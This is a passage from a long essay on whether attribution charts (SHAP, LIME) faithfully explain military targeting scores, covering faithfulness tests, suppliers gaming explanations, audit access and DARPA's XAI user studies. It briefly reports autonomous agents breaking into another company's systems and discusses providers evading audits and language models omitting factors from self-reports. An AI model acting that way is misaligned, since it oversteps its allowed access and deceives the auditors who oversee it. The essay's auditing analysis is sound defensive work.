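Deletion also works badly when the model's confidence is very high. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) gives the example of two clues that each support a prediction. Deleting one might lower the log-odds substantially, from 4.5 to 2.8, while the probability falls only from 98.9% to 94.3%. A tester looking at the probability would conclude that the clue hardly mattered. *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026) therefore compares deletion results only between cases with similar initial confidence. This precaution matters for targeting scores because reviewers mostly see charts for people with high scores.

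Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, ran into this difficulty with models that predict malnutrition levels in the regions of Madagascar. They set the top k features to their averages and computed a fidelity score:

fidelity = 1 − |output before − output after| / |output before|

When Ralinirina and colleagues tested a boosted-tree model explained with SHAP, fidelity was 0.620 whether they removed 3, 5, 10, 41 or 82 of the 83 features. With LIME, it ranged from 0.620 to 0.622. They attribute this to overconfidence, saying that when the outputs are always near 0 or 1, the measure can no longer be used to distinguish a good ranking from a bad one.

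The figures are also consistent with a good ranking. A fidelity of 0.62 means that the output changed by 38% on average, and deleting the first three features was enough to produce the whole change. This would happen if the model relied mainly on those three features. A comparison with a random order could have distinguished between the two readings.

Ralinirina and colleagues also interpret a fidelity near 1 as a sign that the deleted features matter, but their formula gives 1 when deleting them changes nothing. LIME's top three features for a neural network scored 0.984, which they present as evidence that the network uses those features. By the formula, that score means deleting all three changed the output by less than 2%. The dataset had only 253 records, of which the researchers audited 30. The study is better evidence about how a fidelity score can fail than about SHAP or LIME.

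### Scrambling the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced a test that needs no deletion. The tester replaces a neural network's learned weights with random numbers, all at once or layer by layer, and generates the explanation again. The weights hold everything the network has learned, so an explanation that looks the same afterwards cannot depend on what the network learned. This is a real danger with images, because a simple edge detector produces outlines that resemble several kinds of saliency map, even though it doesn't use the network. Tomsett and colleagues included an edge detector among the methods they compared for this reason.

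Failing the test is strong evidence against a method, but passing it proves little. A method that gave the shortest bar to the most important source and the longest to the least important would pass, because its bars would change along with the model. For tabular data, SHAP and LIME compute their bars from the classifier's own outputs, so they are almost certain to pass.

The result of a test can also depend on how the tester sets it up. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that results varied with the data and the task. Two gradient methods both passed once the task was changed, which left no reason to prefer either. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) adds that the result may depend on how the tester randomises the model's weights.

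### Planting a rule

Testers can check an attribution method on a model built to use known features. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, did this with images and found that some methods credited features that did not matter. A model may ignore a feature planted in its training data if it can do well without it. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) therefore also reassigns the labels, so that the original features predict them less well and the model has to use the planted feature, such as a watermark.

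Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, wrote small neural networks by hand so that each followed a known rule exactly. When the rule was a weighted sum, every method recovered it almost perfectly. When the rule required several conditions at once, the average squared error was zero for integrated gradients, 0.010 for a program that estimates Shapley values by sampling, about 0.06 for LIME and 0.355 for KernelSHAP. The sampling program and KernelSHAP estimate the same Shapley values, so the gap between them comes from the estimation, not from Shapley's formula. Computing the values exactly avoids this error and is practical for a chart with five sources.

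Planted rules are also good at catching simple mistakes. The DeepLIFT method had an error of 62.9 on a rule it should have handled easily. Lee and colleagues traced this to a normalisation step that a popular software library applied in the wrong place, and correcting it brought the error to zero. A supplier of targeting software could run such tests before delivery at little cost.

The weak point of these experiments is the answer key, because someone has to decide what the right bars are for a joint effect. If the key splits the 50-point bonus in the running example equally between phone contact and site visits, SHAP passes. If the key gives each source the number of points the man would lose without it, SHAP is off by 25 points on both. Lee and colleagues derived their keys by setting inputs to a reference value, usually zero, which is a reasonable choice but not the only possible one.

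How well the bars match the model also depends on the scale of the score. Delaunay planted code words such as "velvet" in routine clinical notes and told language models to treat the case as an emergency when the words appeared. SHAP recovered rules that needed only one of two words more reliably from log-odds when the probabilities were extreme, but it recovered rules that needed both words better from probabilities. The engineer's choice of scale therefore determines which kind of joint effect the chart handles worse.

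*AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark for tabular data, acknowledges that success on planted rules may not carry over to real data. Nobody knows the true attributions for real data, which is why researchers plant rules.

### Intervening inside a model

With a neural network, a tester can also change something in the middle of the computation. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, did this with GPT-2 Small, a small, older language model. They used a sparse autoencoder, which re-describes a network's internal activity as a long list of features, few of them active at once. They then trained a probe, a small separate classifier, to tell from these features whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. SHAP divided the probe's output among the features. To test the features' effects, the researchers increased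 them one at a time inside the language model and measured the change in its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

Across 116 features, the size of the SHAP value had a correlation of 0.26 with the size of the effect for a linear probe and 0.28 for a small neural network probe. For direction, the correlations were −0.05 and −0.16, neither distinguishable from zero. A feature with a large positive SHAP value was thus somewhat more likely to matter, but the sign did not indicate which word it favoured. SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input agreed with one another much better than with the effects, with correlations among the methods of 0.42 to 0.80 for the neural probe.

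Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew what had changed. After they added a short clause containing an emotional word to a neutral sentence, SHAP ranked a feature whose activity had changed above a randomly chosen one 79% of the time. After they deleted the only emotional word from a sentence, it did so 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The language model's preference still moved in the expected direction for 77% of the deletions, so the deletions had an effect that SHAP failed to locate.

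SHAP probably doesn't account for all of this mismatch. The SHAP values explain the probe, while the measured effects come from the language model. SHAP divides the linear probe's output exactly, so much of the mismatch probably lies between the probe and the language model. The finding is still relevant to targeting software because, if a supplier draws the chart from a simplified copy of the classifier, the bars can describe the copy exactly but misrepresent the classifier that scored the man.

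### Good averages and bad charts

These three 2026 studies are compatible. Balfaqih and Arief showed that the features SHAP ranks highly matter much more than random ones. The correlations of 0.26 and 0.28 in the language model are also better than chance, but individual features could still be badly misjudged. The flat 0.62 from Madagascar is an average that no longer changed with what the researchers deleted. None of these figures is the probability that a particular person's chart is right.

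An average change of 18.3 points could mean that every shipment's score moved by about that much, or that three in ten moved by 61 points and the rest did not move. Similarly, a fidelity of 0.62 could come from a model whose output fell to zero for 38% of the records and did not change for the others. The freight ranking was also an average over many shipments. Deleting the Nigeria indicator may reveal a lot about shipments going to Nigeria, but there is nothing to delete for a shipment going to Zambia.

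In the freight study, all six models predicted with near certainty that a shipment of test kits to Nigeria would go by air. For most of the models, SHAP's bar for the quantity shipped pointed towards air, while LIME's pointed away from it. Balfaqih and Arief explain that both can be correct, because SHAP compares the quantity with that of other shipments, while LIME estimates how a slightly larger quantity would change the prediction. Both methods had comfortably passed the deletion test, but that result doesn't help a reader interpret the conflicting bars.

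Tomsett and colleagues measured this gap between average and individual faithfulness. For each of 10,000 images, they used deletion tests to rank four attribution methods and the edge detector. They then computed how consistent the rankings were across images, on a scale where 1 means the same order every time and 0 means chance. The highest value was 0.48, or 0.37 without the edge detector, and researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The method with the best average therefore could not be relied on to rank best on the next image. The order reversed when the researchers deleted the least important pixels first, and the edge detector was among the best in that test. They tested one network on one set of small images, and they claim only that such tests can be unreliable.

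Attributions can be more faithful on tabular data, but this varies by dataset. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) compared SHAP's and LIME's feature rankings with how sensitive models were to each feature. On Californian house prices, the rank correlations were 0.63 for SHAP and 0.71 for LIME, and both methods broke the paper's faithfulness rule 6% of the time. On wine quality, which was predicted from eleven correlated chemical measurements, the correlations fell to about 0.3 and the violations rose to 26% for SHAP and 20% for LIME. All four correlations were still far above chance. The inputs to a targeting score, such as data on one man's phone, movements and friends, are likely to be correlated too.

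Good averages don't refute the theorem about random guessing either, since it concerns the worst classifiers and not the typical one.

### Testing one person's chart

A test for a single score has to use that person's record and the installed classifier, without retraining, and check a definite claim. Shanklin and colleagues argue that any test of faithfulness involves three choices: how to interpret the explanation as a claim about the model, which altered inputs are relevant to that claim, and how to combine the results.

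In one example, a lender refuses an applicant a loan. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 units of log-odds to the applicant's risk, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 units and recent credit applications add 2.5. The Shapley method gives the first two factors 2 units each, so a letter with room for two reasons names missed payments and recent applications. If the record of credit use is a clerical error, correcting it would remove 4 units, more than correcting either of the factors in the letter. The letter correctly identifies the two largest Shapley shares, but it gives the applicant no reason to check the record of credit use.

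A reviewer who doubts a source needs its bar to show how many points the score would drop if that source were removed. For the man with a score of 80, SHAP's bars are 35, 30 and 5 points, but the real drops are 60, 55 and 5. The correlation between the two sets is nearly perfect, at 0.997, even though two of the three bars are wrong by 25 points. The test should therefore report the largest error in points.

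The choice of which inputs to remove can reverse which method looks more faithful. Gradient times input, with bars of 60, 55 and 5, predicts the effect of all three single removals exactly. But if the reviewer removes phone contact and site visits together, it predicts a drop of 115 points, while SHAP correctly predicts the actual drop of 65. The test therefore has to cover the removals that a plausible mistake would cause, including joint ones such as removing everything that came from a brother's phone.

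Replacements for missing data should come from real people rather than feature averages. An engineer can swap in the complete phone records of several residents who otherwise resemble the man and report the range of resulting scores. If only some scores fall below the threshold, the reviewer learns that the man's status depends on what one assumes about the missing records, which a single bar cannot show.

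For a chart with five sources, most of this takes little extra computation. Software that computes exact Shapley values already calculates the score for all 32 combinations of sources, so it could print the five scores that result from removing each source in turn beside the bars. It would have to do this separately for every person, because a bar that is accurate for one person can be off by 25 points for another.

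## When the supplier of the chart has a stake in how it looks

Deletion tests and single-source removals help someone who wants to know whether a chart is right, but the chart's supplier may prefer that nobody finds out. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings from adversarial ones. In a cooperative setting, such as a company building a skin cancer detector with the doctors who will use it, both sides want the most informative explanation. In an adversarial setting, such as a bank explaining a refused loan to a customer who might sue for discrimination, the bank wants an explanation the customer cannot contest.

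Their examples are civilian, but suppliers of targeting scores can have similar interests. A vendor wants the army to renew its contract, which is more likely if reviewers find the charts sensible. A unit with a quota of targets loses time whenever a reviewer rejects one. An agency under investigation for killing a civilian needs the score to rest on respectable evidence, and it may draw the chart after learning what the investigators object to.

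The supplier and the reviewer often do share the aim of attacking only members of the armed group. But Bordt and colleagues point out that explanations build trust only if the recipient can test them and the two sides keep dealing with each other, so that giving a false one has consequences. A reviewer who approves an attack may never learn whether the dead man was a member, so the supplier may face no consequences for a misleading chart.

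The supplier of a chart can choose the method, its settings, the reference data and even the classifier. Many combinations are defensible, so a reviewer cannot simply ask for the one correct chart. For the man with a score of 80, site visits get a bar of 30 points when he is compared with a person with nothing on record, and no bar when he is compared with someone who shops at the watched market. An agency that does not want to discuss how it obtained its location data can choose the second chart and say that shoppers are the more relevant comparison. That may well be true, but a reviewer who sees only the finished chart cannot tell whether it was the agency's reason.

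The choice of classifier is even harder to challenge. Bordt and colleagues trained a linear model and a random forest on diabetes data. The two agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their SHAP charts differed for a patient on whom they agreed. On breast cancer data, charts from a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from those of a classifier trained on random labels. These illustrations don't show how often this happens. Patel notes that researchers have also shown that someone can hide a biased classifier behind innocent-looking SHAP and LIME charts.

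*Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) takes a more favourable view and recommends SHAP for every transaction that a fraud detection system scores, partly because Shapley values have the mathematical properties "required for defensible audit trails". But Shapley values have those properties whichever reference is used, so both of the agency's possible charts would qualify.

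### Fixing the settings in advance

Psychologists have a similar problem with statistics, because a researcher who tries enough analyses will eventually find one with the desired result. One remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses and analysis plans before running the experiment. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) discusses doing the same in machine learning. For a targeting system, the army would fix the method, the reference group, the treatment of absent features, the grouping into sources and the random seed before the software scored anyone. Patel fixed every setting for the income model before looking at the final results. Patel also recorded a hash of the random forest, a short code that changes if any part of the model changes, and checked it at the end.

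Registering a fixed reference stops the agency from switching to market shoppers for one awkward case, but the agency can still try ten references on old cases and register the one it likes best. It also prevents the army from adapting the reference to a town where everybody shops at a watched site.

Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, studied how well an auditor can detect cherry-picked explanations. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed a decision, such as a higher income for a refused borrower. In one test, a hypothetical supplier claimed to prefer explanations that changed as few features as possible, but secretly avoided any that involved sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor with the supplier's code would have found nothing wrong after checking the first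 ten people, although eight explanations among the first 100 people broke the stated rule.

Quality measures did not expose the selection either. The researchers made 100 comparisons between explanations that avoided the sensitive features and explanations that could use any feature. In 25 of them, the restricted explanations changed fewer features on average, so they looked better. Hinns and colleagues conclude that an auditor who reproduces a declared run learns only that the declared procedure could have produced the explanation, because the supplier may have tried others and dropped them. They want regulators to agree on specifications for each field, and they want random seeds set by a policy rather than by the supplier. In an army, the reviewers' side would choose the settings. The specification would have to cover data preparation, since choices such as age bands also change the bars.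 Patel says engineers rarely record these choices alongside the explanation.

Showing several charts gives the supplier less choice over what the reader sees. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes a card with several SHAP explanations, their stability, and information on whether they connect to the prediction. The card can include that last item only if the model has no strong joint effects, so it could not do so for the classifier with the 50-point bonus.

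### Recomputation by an independent party

An independent examiner who has the model, the man's record and the declared settings can redraw the chart. This exposes invented bars and undeclared settings, but the supplier must hand over the model or at least let the examiner run it.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, asked whether outsiders without access to the model could audit its explanations by pooling many people's decisions and explanations and checking them against one another. They proved that the number of cases needed is roughly inversely proportional to the share of the population that each explanation covers. In an example they constructed with 20 features, a linear explanation that is wrong for fewer than one in six of the cases it covers can cover at most about one case in 1.2 billion, so the audit would need more people than live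 in any country at war. The result applies to methods such as LIME and gradients, but not to SHAP, because it is unclear which region of cases a SHAP chart describes. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg see no solution except giving auditors more access to the model.

The party under investigation may decide how much access investigators get. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) describe such a case in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* After autonomous agents built by OpenAI broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, three researchers carried out the only external investigation, working for six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. A military agency could cite secrecy to justify tighter limits.

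If an examiner with limited time checks only the sources with tall bars, a supplier has an incentive to give a doubtful source a short bar. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) analyses this incentive for language models that report which factors influenced their answers. If the report determines what the auditors check, leaving out a factor can be advantageous. Choosing a small share of the checks without regard to the report removes the incentive, and the total number of checks can stay the same. For targeting charts, examiners could choose some of the people and some of the sources at random.

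Even full access does not remove the original difficulty. Bordt and colleagues note that an examiner with the source code and training data can confirm that the supplier computed the chart properly, but has no standard of correctness for rejecting the supplier's classifier or reference group in favour of another. Recomputing the chart can therefore expose a false one, but it does not prevent the supplier from choosing whichever classifier and reference group give a convenient result.

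### Querying the model on real cases

Bordt and colleagues advise that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the supplier's explanations and test the model directly. The examiner of a targeting system could submit the records of people whom investigators have cleared, such as shopkeepers and lorry drivers, and count how many score 60 or more. The examiner could also remove a source from one man's record and read off the new score. Neither result depends on the supplier's choice of reference.

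*XAudit* (2022) offers a partial defence of explanations, which substantially reduced the average number of queries an auditor needed in its experiments. But the paper leaves incorrect explanations to future work, and an examiner has to worry about those when the supplier has a stake in the result.

Querying can also fail, because a supplier who recognises an audit can answer differently. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements in its public ad library, ran the same searches itself and deleted what it found. The regulators then saw a cleaner library, although Meta had not set up systematic filtering.

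A supplier may need to falsify very few answers to pass an audit. Suppose an auditor submits 400 cases, half from each of two groups, to see whether a classifier flags one group more often, and the gap is one percentage point over the permitted limit. Godinot and colleagues calculate that changing two answers can bring the gap within the limit. The auditor can include cases whose true answers are already known, but by the paper's formula, 20 such cases would catch two changed answers only about 10% of the time. If the supplier had to change 40 answers, the chance of detection would be 88%.

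Their protocol requires the supplier to answer a much larger set of cases and commit to the answers. The auditor then retrieves a selection using a cryptographic technique that hides which cases it contains. Since the supplier doesn't know which answers the auditor will check, it has to falsify many more of them to be confident of passing. An army would also already have known answers in the scores that the system issued before anyone announced an audit, provided that nobody has edited the log. *Who Audits the Auditor?* (2026) describes an unalterable log for fraud predictions and their explanations, but concedes that the log cannot show that the server computed them honestly.

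Access to the inside of a model makes false answers easier to spot. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to audit 1,500 small classifiers. Access to the classifiers' internal layers was decisive when the task was to detect that a developer had reported the model's response to a different input. When the task was to measure the gap between two groups, the number of queries and the auditor's computing power mattered more. An examiner who can only submit queries may therefore be able to estimate how often a system flags civilians, but will find it harder to establish that the answers are genuine.

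### Cryptographic proof and secure hardware

A supplier can also prove where a chart came from without revealing the model. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that does this for LIME. The supplier first publishes a commitment, a string of characters that fixes the model's internal numbers without disclosing them. For each person, it then issues the score, the chart and a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone verify a computation without seeing the private numbers in it. LIME needs randomly altered copies of the person's record, and ExpProof generates them from two random numbers, one the supplier committed to earlier and one the checker sends. This prevents the supplier from rerunning the program until it gets a chart it likes.

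In tests on small neural networks with 14 to 23 features, producing a proof took at most about a minute and a half, and checking it took about an eighth of a second. That would fit into a three-minute review, but each chart used only 300 altered copies, compared with 5,000 in Patel's experiment. Proofs for SHAP would probably take longer with a larger reference group, which requires more runs of the classifier.

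A valid proof rules out invented bars, undeclared settings and the use of one model for the score and another for the chart. It doesn't make LIME faithful, since a chart that leaves out almost all of the joint bonus could also have a valid proof. It also doesn't show that the input is correct, and would still be valid if the phone attributed to a suspect were his brother's. A loan applicant supplies his own details and can see if they are wrong, whereas an army supplies the record of a man it suspects.

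Yadav and colleagues also acknowledge that ExpProof cannot help if the committed model is corrupt and gives biased predictions with innocuous explanations. They point to proofs of training as the remedy. *ZKBoost* (2026) provides one for XGBoost models. The proof shows that the model came from running the declared training program on a dataset the supplier had committed to, without revealing the model or the data. This would expose a supplier who departed from the declared program, but it could not show that the people engineers had labelled as members really were members.

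Secure hardware offers a different kind of assurance. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains how a processor can isolate a program so that even the machine's operating system cannot read or alter it, then sign a report identifying the code it loaded. According to *Who Audits the Auditor?*, this typically slows tree-based models by only 10% to 30%. But Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution*, point out that existing systems of this kind verify only the program's initial state. They propose software that also monitors the run and links the result to its inputs and outputs. Anyone relying on this evidence must still trust the processor's manufacturer, which for many armies would be a foreign company.

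### Attributions as a debugging tool

Bordt and colleagues exempt debugging from their criticism. An engineer looking for faults in his own classifier gains nothing from a flattering chart, and he can benefit from being free to choose among references. A comparison with other shoppers, for instance, may prompt him to check whether the training data include enough civilians who both shop at the market and phone a member. If he draws the wrong conclusion from the chart, he can correct it by testing the model further before anyone uses the score.

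The same company may employ this engineer and a salesman who shows the engineer's charts to the army. The engineer's honesty doesn't make the sales presentation honest, because somebody else chooses its charts. An army could let a vendor's engineers use attributions as they like during development, but require that the charts its reviewers see be made with settings the vendor did not choose.

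## What DARPA's Explainable AI program built for analysts and found

Analysts who receive a classifier's scores usually cannot keep testing it until they understand it, as an engineer can. From 2017 to 2021, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, ran a program for people in this position. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), a briefing for prospective bidders, defined the intended user as someone who depends on a system's decisions and needs to understand the reasons for them. With a good explanation, this person would know why the system made one recommendation and not another, when it succeeds or fails, and when to trust it.

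DARPA set its researchers two problems, which it called autonomy and data analytics. The first concerned operators who send drones and other self-directed machines on missions, and the second concerned intelligence analysts. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes analysts whose software searches large collections of data and recommends items, many of them false alarms. The analyst must decide which items to report as evidence, which to pursue further, and whether each one supports or contradicts the current hypothesis. A reviewer of targeting scores has much the same job, but there a false alarm means that a person was wrongly flagged.

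### Three ways to get an explanation

The program assumed that accuracy and explainability conflict. A chart in the 2016 briefing placed deep learning at the accurate but opaque end and decision trees at the other. The chart was labeled "notional", meaning that it illustrated an idea rather than plotting measurements. Rudin's three if-then rules for predicting rearrest are one counterexample to the assumption. DARPA hoped to weaken the conflict with three strategies.

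Deep explanation changes a neural network so that people can interpret its internal features, or trains another network to produce explanations. For example, a team led by Raytheon BBN matched individual neurons to concepts such as wheels and handlebars. Its system could then generate the explanation that an object was a bicycle because it had two wheels and handlebars. The interpretable models strategy uses programs whose structure people can follow from the start, such as lists of rules. Model induction, as in LIME, leaves the classifier unchanged and infers a simpler model from how its outputs respond to different inputs.

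These strategies offer different grounds for expecting a faithful explanation. An interpretable model's structure produces its output, so an explanation can come directly from the computation. Model induction explains a substitute model, which may work differently from the original. A network trained to write explanations is riskier still. Gunning and Aha mention a design in which this second network explains the first without explicitly identifying the features the first one uses, so it could learn to write convincing reasons that had no part in the decision.

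DARPA selected eleven developer teams. Five worked only on data analytics, three only on autonomy and three on both. In his briefing, Gunning had anticipated budgets of roughly $800,000 to $2 million per team per year and asked for structured data, the kind found in tables and logs, in addition to images and video. But the first test problems that the data-analytics teams chose mostly involved pictures, video and text, such as answering questions about photographs, detecting pedestrians and recognising what people do in cooking videos. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about a score computed from phone records and location data.

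### What the program measured

A twelfth team, at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. In its account, a good explanation satisfies the user and corrects his mental model, which is his idea of how the system works. A better mental model then improves his work and teaches him when to trust the system. The program's main measures follow these steps:

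| Measure | What the researchers wanted to know |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Do users rate the explanation as clear and useful? |
| Mental model | Do they understand the system, and can they predict its output in new cases? |
| Task performance | Do they do their own job better? |
| Appropriate trust | Do they know when to accept the system's output and when to reject it? |

The Naval Research Laboratory, the program's independent evaluator, drew up a common template for the experiments. Each team would compare three groups of people using its system: one given full explanations, one given partial explanations and one given none. Each team would also test a conventional system that could not produce explanations.

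Gunning and Aha argue that researchers must judge an explanation by how much it helps people, which requires experiments with people. That is a sensible test of usefulness, but their measures don't list faithfulness separately. A user who rates an explanation as accurate is reporting that it seems plausible to him. Better task performance doesn't show that an explanation is faithful either, as Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the random highlights showed. The mental-model test comes closest to measuring faithfulness, because someone who can predict the system's output in new cases must have learned something true about it. But he may have learned it just by watching the outputs, so the comparison with people who saw no explanation is essential.

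### Shares of a fake-news verdict

Texas A&M University led one of the data-analytics teams, and its fake-news detector had a display much like a contribution chart. *Machine Learning Explanations to Prevent Overtrust in Fake News Detection* (Mohseni, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes an interface that showed a headline, a list of related articles and a prediction of whether the story was true. A donut chart divided the prediction among the headline, the text of an article and the article's source. Bars showed the relative weight of each related article, and a heatmap coloured the words that mattered most.

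The researchers recruited 220 online workers and kept the data from 201 of them. Each participant went through a queue of stories, half of them fake, and had to pick 12 true ones to share. The researchers arranged the queue so that the detector was wrong about one story in four. Some participants had no detector and some saw only its predictions. The others also saw the heatmap, the charts, or both.

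Of the stories shared by people without the detector, 68% were true, compared with 75% for people who had the detector and all the explanations. That difference was at the edge of statistical significance. But explanations did not significantly improve on the prediction alone, nor did they significantly help people guess what the detector would predict for new stories. The group with every display guessed correctly 62% of the time and the heatmap group 55%, where chance would be 50%. One participant wrote that they had felt sure they understood the detector, but then matched only about one of its last four predictions.

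The displays did affect people's opinion of the detector:

| Display | Participants' average estimate of the detector's accuracy | Agreement with its predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 53% | about 70% |
| Word heatmap | 46% | 51% |
| Bars and donut chart | 59% | about 70% |
| All displays | 50% | about 70% |

Mohseni and colleagues conclude that explanations helped people avoid trusting the detector too much. They suggest that the heatmap group lost confidence in it after discovering that it relied on keywords. But the detector was right 75% of the time in every group, and people who saw only its predictions estimated its accuracy at 53%, so on average they already underestimated it without explanations. The low agreement in the heatmap group could be underreliance, meaning that people rejected correct predictions, or it could reflect less use of the detector, since this group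 opened its predictions less often than the group with all the displays.

The charts also had a weakness that the experiment did not test. The prediction was an average over four models, but the donut chart came from only one of them, a set of 60 decision trees that imitated a neural network, and the bars came from another. Even a perfectly accurate donut chart would therefore have described only part of what produced the prediction. A targeting system would have the same weakness if it averaged several classifiers but drew its chart from the one that was easiest to explain.

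### Bars beside a video

The University of Texas at Dallas built its explanations on an interpretable model. Its system answers questions about cooking videos, such as whether a person cut an orange on a plate. A neural network labels the actions, objects and places in each frame, and a probabilistic model then corrects the labels and answers the question. The display marks the relevant stretches of video and shows a bar for each label, such as "cut", "orange" and "plate". The bars show probabilities between 0 and 1 and, unlike those in a contribution chart, do not add up to a score.

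*Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2020) reports a DARPA-funded experiment that tested the display on 160 online workers. Each person answered 20 yes-or-no questions about videos and saw the correct answer after each one. The system was right on 16 of the 20. One group worked without the system, and another saw only its answers. A third group also saw the real explanations, and a fourth saw explanations that belonged to other questions.

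People given the real explanations made fewer errors than any other group. The answers alone did not significantly help. People given mismatched explanations made more errors than those given the answers alone or those who worked without the system. They also agreed less often with the system's answers, which were the same in every group, so the bad explanations had led them to reject good answers.

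This is the program's clearest published evidence that an explanation's accuracy matters to the people who use it, but the setting was unusually favourable because participants could click on a marked stretch of video and see whether anyone cut an orange. Nourani and colleagues did not test the bars separately, so the video markers may have produced most of the benefit. An analyst looking at a tall bar for phone contact can't replay the calls to find out whether the man belongs to an armed group. At most, the chart might help him in a comparable way by pointing him to records he can check.

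The mismatched explanations were probably easy to recognise as wrong because they came from questions about other activities. Participants rated them less helpful than the real ones. The experiment therefore shows how people react to explanations that seem wrong, but not how they react to plausible explanations that are wrong.

After the 20 questions, the researchers asked participants to predict the system's answers to 20 new ones. Neither kind of explanation made a significant difference to how well they did. Nourani and colleagues suspect that participants had seen too few of the system's errors to learn why it made them. So people could use the explanations to check single answers without learning how the system worked.

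### Bars that the system itself adds up

The most faithful bars in these studies came from Oregon State University, which worked on autonomy. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, built a simple war game in which a program chooses which quarter of the map to attack. For each option, it predicts six kinds of future gain or loss, such as the points for destroying an enemy fort or the penalty for damaging a friendly one. It adds up the six predictions and picks the option with the highest total:

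value of an action = sum of its six predicted gains and losses

The display showed the six numbers as bars. They have the adding-up property, and nobody had to estimate them afterwards, because the program uses these same numbers to choose. In a later study, *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), similar bars substantially helped people understand a program. The paper contrasts them with saliency maps, which are computed after the fact and may be unfaithful. The bars show how much each expected consequence contributed to a choice, whereas a contribution chart shows how much each piece of information did.

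In a laboratory study by Anderson and colleagues, 124 students with no training in AI tried to predict each of 14 choices the program made before seeing it. Afterwards, about a quarter saw the bars, others saw saliency maps showing which parts of the game influenced the program's predictions, and the rest saw both or neither. At the end, all the students described how the program made its decisions, and the researchers scored their descriptions.

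Only the group with both displays scored significantly higher than the group with neither. Pooled together, the students who had seen the bars, with or without maps, did better than the rest. Eight students, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed a flaw in the program. It predicted heavy penalties for hitting friendly units even when it was attacking enemies, because it had sometimes attacked at random during training. This supports using attributions for debugging, although eight is a small number and most students who saw the bars did not report the flaw.

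The students' predictions were much less encouraging. No group improved over the 14 choices, and the most helpful display varied by choice. One choice depended on how heavily the program weighted its own remaining health, and every student who had seen only the bars got it wrong. On three other choices, the students with both displays did worst and those with neither did best. Some students with both displays complained that there was too much to take in. That group ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups together, even though they had at least eight minutes per choice.

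These bars matched the computation exactly, but people still struggled to predict what the program would do. Neither the fake-news study nor the video study found a significant improvement in prediction over showing the output alone. This is a serious gap for a reviewer, because asking what a man's score would be without the phone records is asking for a prediction.

### What the program concluded

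By the end, about 12,700 people had taken part in the program's user studies. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a July 2021 slide deck by DARPA program manager Turek, reports that researchers guided about 1,900 of them through the experiments, in person or by video call. The other 10,800 worked unsupervised, many through online job sites. This large total provides little evidence about intelligence analysts, because the studies of fake news and cooking videos used online workers and the war game used students.

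Turek reports that people prefer systems that give explanations with their decisions over systems that give only decisions. This finding is about satisfaction, so an army should not treat it as a reason to trust a chart, though it helps explain why a supplier would want to include one.

Turek also concluded that explanations improve performance only when the task is difficult enough for them to help. At four of the 14 choices in the war game, at least three quarters of the students who saw no explanation predicted correctly, which left little room for improvement. Deciding whether a stranger belongs to an armed group is difficult, but an explanation is useful only if it contains something that helps with the difficult part.

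Turek also reports that explanations help more when the AI is wrong, especially in unusual cases. This is the most promising result for a reviewer, whose main purpose is to catch errors. If a system labels a video as showing someone cutting an orange but marks a moment when he was washing a carrot, the explanation exposes the mistake. The chart for a targeting score could expose a strange rule in the classifier or a record that the reviewer knows to be false, but the score can also be wrong without any such sign, because a militia member and a shopkeeper with the same records would get the same chart.

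The effort of interpreting an explanation can also make people perform worse, as it seems to have done for the students with two displays. A contribution chart would be more informative with intervals, several references and the effects of removing each source, but a reviewer with three minutes might make less use of it. Designers would have to test the fuller chart on reviewers under realistic time limits.

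Finally, Turek notes that the measures can change over time. First impressions may be one cause. *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI Systems* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2021) reports another experiment with cooking videos, which varied whether people saw the system's strengths or its weaknesses first. Those who saw the strengths first understood better what the system could do, but they relied on it too much and made significantly more errors. Those who saw the weaknesses first made fewer errors but underrated the system. A vendor that trains reviewers on its system's most successful cases could therefore make them less likely to notice mistakes later.

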